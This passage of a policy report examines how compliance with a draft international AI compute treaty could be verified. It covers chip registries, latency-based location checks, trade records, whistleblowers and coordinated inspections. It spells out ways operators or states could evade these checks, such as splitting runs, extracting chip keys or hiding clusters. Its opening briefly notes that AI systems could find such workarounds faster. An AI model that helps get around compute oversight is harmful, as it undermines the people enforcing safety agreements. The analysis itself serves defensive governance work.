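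Checks on memory don't require inspectors to tell one kind of output from another. However, Clymer thinks frequent erasing may be impractical, because inspectors may not know about all the memory in an operator's hardware. Accounting for computing requires a good estimate of what the chips could have done at full efficiency, since any underestimate leaves room for secret work.

Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that interconnect limits might fail if developers spent most of their computing on generating training data. Better algorithms could also weaken the stricter measures, for example by dividing a model into thousands of parts, each small enough to upload between erasures. Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around these measures, but warns that AI systems that can do the research themselves could do so much sooner.

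## Inspecting and accounting for all sites together

Inspectors can use bandwidth caps and checks on inference only at sites they already know about. To find out whether a run is also using other sites, they have to account for all AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends tracking chips rather than electricity or algorithms, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up too little space. Accounting for chips also works however an operator divides a run, since a run at ten sites needs at least as many chips as the same run at one.

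### How complete a chip registry has to be

A chip registry lists every AI chip and its owner. Owners have to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip, and inspectors compare the list with what they find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that registries are especially effective against runs at many small sites, because these runs waste computing power and so need more chips.

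Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but the chips are spread across many sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 of the largest sites, some still under construction, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. Inspectors who watched only those sites would miss nearly three-quarters of the total.

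A small gap in the registry can hide a large run. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Suppose 1% of them are missing from the registry and run for 100 days at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed:

200,000 chips × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.30 × 8.64 million seconds = 5 × 10^26 FLOP

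That is 500 times the draft treaty's limit and about eight times the estimate for GPT-5. (An older count of 15.7 million chips would give 4 × 10^26 operations.) Spreading the chips over many small sites would waste much of this computing. But even if the finished model were worth only 8% of the operations performed, as in Rahman's largest case, the run would still equal about 40 times the limit.

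| Share of chips missing | Number of chips | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 0.002% | 400 | 10^24 |

To rule out a run at the draft treaty's limit, a registry could miss no more than about one chip in 50,000. If the chips used 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, about 117 would be enough for such a run, or one in 170,000. The task also gets harder as the number of chips grows. Liang's figures imply about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, although this is rough because some sites are unfinished. A registry that missed 1% of them would leave out 440,000 chips, which could perform about 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The computing power that chip makers add each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

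Estimates from public data are far too imprecise to find gaps this small. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives its figures as ranges, most of which span a factor of about two. It counts delivered chips, whether or not they are running, and doesn't track retired ones. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. The other 4 to 8 million were presumably in transit, in storage or waiting for installation, where a data center inspector would not see them.

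A registry therefore has to follow individual chips from the factory to the scrapyard. The draft treaty's register wouldn't do this, because it lists only clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Even an error-free register would omit 400 chips kept in 25 groups of 16. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls a list of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary, but it is about large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of chips running for several months. Enforcing a rule that 400 chips can break requires a more detailed list.

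Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of all the chips sold and a third of China's total. The Chinese government may know about these chips and could declare them under a treaty. But the United States would have trouble checking the declaration, because its estimate of how many chips to expect could be wrong by hundreds of thousands.

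### Checking where chips are by signal delay

A registry shows where chips are supposed to be. Brass and Aarne proposed a way to check this remotely in 2024, as Rahman describes. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, using a secret key. The server measures how long the answer takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

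maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that answers a landmark within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km from it. If the operator might be using a radio link, the limit is 1,500 km, because radio signals travel faster through air. An operator can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. Inspectors can narrow down the chip's location by using several landmarks.

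Real networks make the result less precise. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between sites 1,000 km apart, which would only show that the chip was within 2,100 km of the landmark. That may be enough to reveal that a chip has left the country, but not that it has moved from a declared data center to a warehouse across town. To detect the shorter move, inspectors would need a landmark in or near the data center. A round trip of 0.1 milliseconds would place the chip within about 10 km.

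An operator can also switch chips off or disconnect them. Rahman argues that authorities would notice if many chips stopped responding at once. A few hundred would be much harder to notice, because hardware routinely fails. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, about one per 50,000 chip-hours, 20 million chips would have more than 9,000 failures a day. Most of these failures are temporary, but some are permanent. Inspectors would need a rule that owners physically present any chip that doesn't respond for more than a few days.

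The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. An operator who extracted the key could put a cheap device at the declared site to respond in place of a chip that was training somewhere else.

The largest gap is in the chips that already exist. Rahman says current hardware lacks this feature and manufacturers can't add it later unless the chip already has suitable firmware. The number of chips roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 would be only a ninth of the total two years later. But an operator who needs a few hundred chips could take them from those 20 million and mix old chips with new ones.

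Offline licensing, proposed by Kulp and colleagues, would require each chip to have a license that expires after a set time. The chip would stop working unless the authority renewed the license, so a missing chip would become useless rather than just raise suspicion. This feature would also have to be built into the chip from the start.

### Combining the records of cloud providers, sellers and banks

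Many developers rent their chips, so cloud providers have records of what they use, but each provider sees only part of the total. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, added the cloud company CoreWeave in April 2026, and has agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic hasn't published its total. Epoch AI estimated that it was probably more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based partly on a memo about Anthropic from OpenAI, its competitor. A regulator with all the providers' records could add up the total directly.

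Seferis and Fist want to use this information sharing against runs divided among several accounts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs identity checks on customers just to enforce its existing chip rules and learn how buyers get around them.

A duty to report can also help show who is responsible for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a cloud provider should normally notice a violation on its own chips before international inspectors do. If the provider reports it, the customer is probably to blame, but if inspectors find it first, they have reason to suspect the provider as well. The same logic applies to a government and the companies on its territory. A duty to report doesn't help if a government trains a banned model in its own data centers.

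Purchase records can reveal chips that never reach a cloud provider. Different parties record the same sale, so a false entry by one creates a mismatch. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia.

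This method worked without access to any building, but trade records show only that goods crossed a border, so investigators still have to find out where they are now. The method also works best for large amounts. Rahman's two-site network would cost $1.6 million, which is one two-thousandth of the gap in the Malaysian figures and too small to notice in national statistics. For smaller purchases, Rahman suggests auditing organizations suspected of buying chips secretly.

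### Whistleblowers

People have to buy, install and repair the chips at every site, and any of them might report what is going on. A program to encourage this needs a safe way to report, protection from retaliation and usually a reward. It needs no new hardware, so it could start immediately. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays people who report financial violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would apply the same idea to chip smuggling.

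The more sites a run uses, the more people know about it. If n people know enough to report the run and each has a probability q of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is:

chance of a report = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The next table applies this to three of Rahman's networks, assuming that five people at each site understand what it is for.

| Sites | People who know | q = 1% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% |
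|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 34 | 170 | 82% | 16% | 1.7% |
| 4,706 | 23,530 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 90% |

A network with thousands of sites would almost certainly leak, even if nearly everyone involved was loyal. But at the draft treaty's limit, where two sites are enough, the program adds little.

The assumption of five people per site may be too high, because an operator could tell technicians that they are maintaining servers for ordinary inference and let only a few managers know about the banned run. People also don't decide independently whether to report the run if they all fear the same police. A foreign reward program may not be able to reach or protect someone inside a secret government project, which is why Rahman rates these programs much lower against states than against companies.

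### Inspecting several sites at once

Simultaneous inspections counter relocation because a run has nowhere to move if inspectors are at every site that could host it. Rahman also recommends coordinated visits for runs spread across many sites, since such runs can survive the loss of a few sites.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check for missing nuclear material by counting items such as fuel assemblies, measuring their properties and comparing the results with the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. But a facility that has secretly removed some of its material could borrow replacements from another facility until the inspectors leave, so they would count the same material twice. Inspecting both facilities at the same time prevents this.

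As with nuclear material, inspectors can detect a shortage of chips by counting them at several sites on the same day, because moving thousands of chips takes trucks, technicians and days of work. If every chip has a serial number that is hard to forge, the visits can happen on different days, because a chip moved between sites to hide a shortage would appear twice in the inspectors' records.

Model weights can be copied, so an operator who sends a checkpoint to another site still has the original, and no site shows a shortage. Over a fast link, even an hour between visits is enough time to move the checkpoint. The operator can also stop the run and keep the checkpoint on hard drives in an office, so if inspectors occupied every suitable data center for a week, a 100-day run would finish a week late.

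Simultaneous visits can still find evidence that separate visits would miss. When inspectors enter one of eight sites, the staff at the other seven have time to delete their logs. If inspectors enter all eight within the same hour, they can compare the sites' records and check whether the managers give the same explanation. But the draft treaty's notice period would give the staff a day to prepare, so simultaneous inspections are much more useful if the sites already have cameras, meters and tamper-proof logs that cover the period before the visit.

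Continuous records also let inspectors compare the data each declared site sends with the data other declared sites receive. If one site sends out 2 TB, the size of an update for a model with one trillion parameters, and no other declared site records receiving it, something outside the register must have received it. The mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures pointed to hidden shipments in the same way. However, ordinary data centers send so much data to outside users that a compressed update could easily go unnoticed. The comparison would work better at sites with interconnect limits, which have less other traffic.

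### What a real inspection program looks like

The New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, according to SIPRI. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year. In one type of visit, inspectors chose a single missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* says the host could cover the warheads to protect secrets as long as inspectors could still count them. Inspectors in a data center could similarly choose a rack at random and count its chips without seeing the operator's code.

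At 18 visits a year, inspectors would need more than three years to visit each of the 60 largest AI data centers once. The draft treaty's limit is similar, at 20 challenge inspections a year. Either rate suits a system in which inspectors check a sample of the declarations in person and continuous monitoring covers the rest.

The New START visits also stopped abruptly when both sides paused them in March 2020 because of the coronavirus, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023). (Rahman's paper says the inspections ran until 2022, which appears to be a mistake.) In January 2023, the United States reported that Russia was refusing to resume them. Russia had complained that sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to get visas, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. An AI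 agreement that relied mainly on visits would have the same weakness, and three years without inspections is a very long time in AI development. Remote checks could continue through such a break if the host didn't switch them off.

In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, or about eight a day, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Even so, inspecting many sites at once would strain an organization of this size. Sending four people to each of the 60 largest AI data centers on the same morning would take 240 inspectors, which is most of the inspectors the IAEA had in 2021, and would cover only about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

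The IAEA's history also shows the limits of accounting for declared material. In the early 1990s, the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, followed by evidence that North Korea had hidden some of its past production, showed that the agency had to look for undeclared facilities as well. AI inspectors would have to do this from the beginning, because a cluster of a few hundred chips is much easier to hide than a plant that produces nuclear material.

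### Whether a state could defeat every check

A determined government might be able to get around all of these measures by leaving chips off the registry, disconnecting them from location checks, paying for them from a secret budget and threatening anyone who might talk. Rahman's ratings partly support this objection.

| Measure | Against private actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
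|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Memory threshold for registration | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. No measure gets a high rating against states, and Rahman accepts that none would stop a determined state on its own. The ratings are one researcher's judgments of how well the measures would work if governments introduced them, not test results.

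The usual reply is that a violator has to defeat every check, because inspectors can detect a violation if just one succeeds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies this idea in six layers of verification. Any layer, if complete, could verify an agreement by itself, and the others would provide backup.

| Layer | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Inspectors may not trust the manufacturer, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
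| Network taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors need a trusted cluster to rerun work, and can't yet reliably detect faked data |
| Whistleblower programs | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | A third party may not be able to check the evidence |

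Suppose each of six layers has a 30% chance of detecting a violation. If the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%, which would be a strong deterrent.

But one decision by a government can weaken several layers at once. China has its own AI chip industry, led by Huawei, and could leave some of the chips it makes unrecorded. Inspectors couldn't rely on security features in those chips, and wouldn't know where to install taps or meters. The registry, location checks and purchase records wouldn't cover these chips either. Interviews would be little help, because inspectors wouldn't know whom to question. With only whistleblowers and intelligence left, the chance of detection falls to 51%, or lower if a crackdown on leaks weakens both.

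The paper also points out that inspectors have to check the declared work and make sure that nobody is using declared chips for undeclared work or hiding other chips. A violator will choose whichever route is least likely to be discovered. If inspectors would catch 90% of false reports from declared sites but only 20% of hidden clusters, the violator will hide a cluster, and the system as a whole will be only about 20% effective, even with better meters at declared sites.

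A violator might also split a training run between hidden and declared chips. If each check ignores training below the overall limit, an operator could do 60% of that amount on hidden chips and 60% on declared ones, exceeding the limit without triggering either check. The paper suggests setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

The argument from independence is therefore strong against a company, which buys its chips from outside suppliers and can't control the police or the courts, but weaker against a state that makes its own chips, unless inspectors also monitor the factories. Counting chips as they leave a factory would be the most direct way to address this weakness, because there are far fewer chip factories than places to hide a cluster. But the volumes are large. Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter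 of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a violator who needs 400 would have to divert only one in 5,000 of that quarter's shipments.

The simple probabilities also leave out the benefit of using a weak result from one check to direct another. A few hundred missing chips or an unexplained transfer of data wouldn't prove a violation, but inspectors can use the two together to decide which owner to question and which site to visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists steps that inspectors could take when the evidence is unclear, starting with a request for an explanation. They could then open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive monitoring, ask the operator to pause some clusters, or recommend limited penalties.
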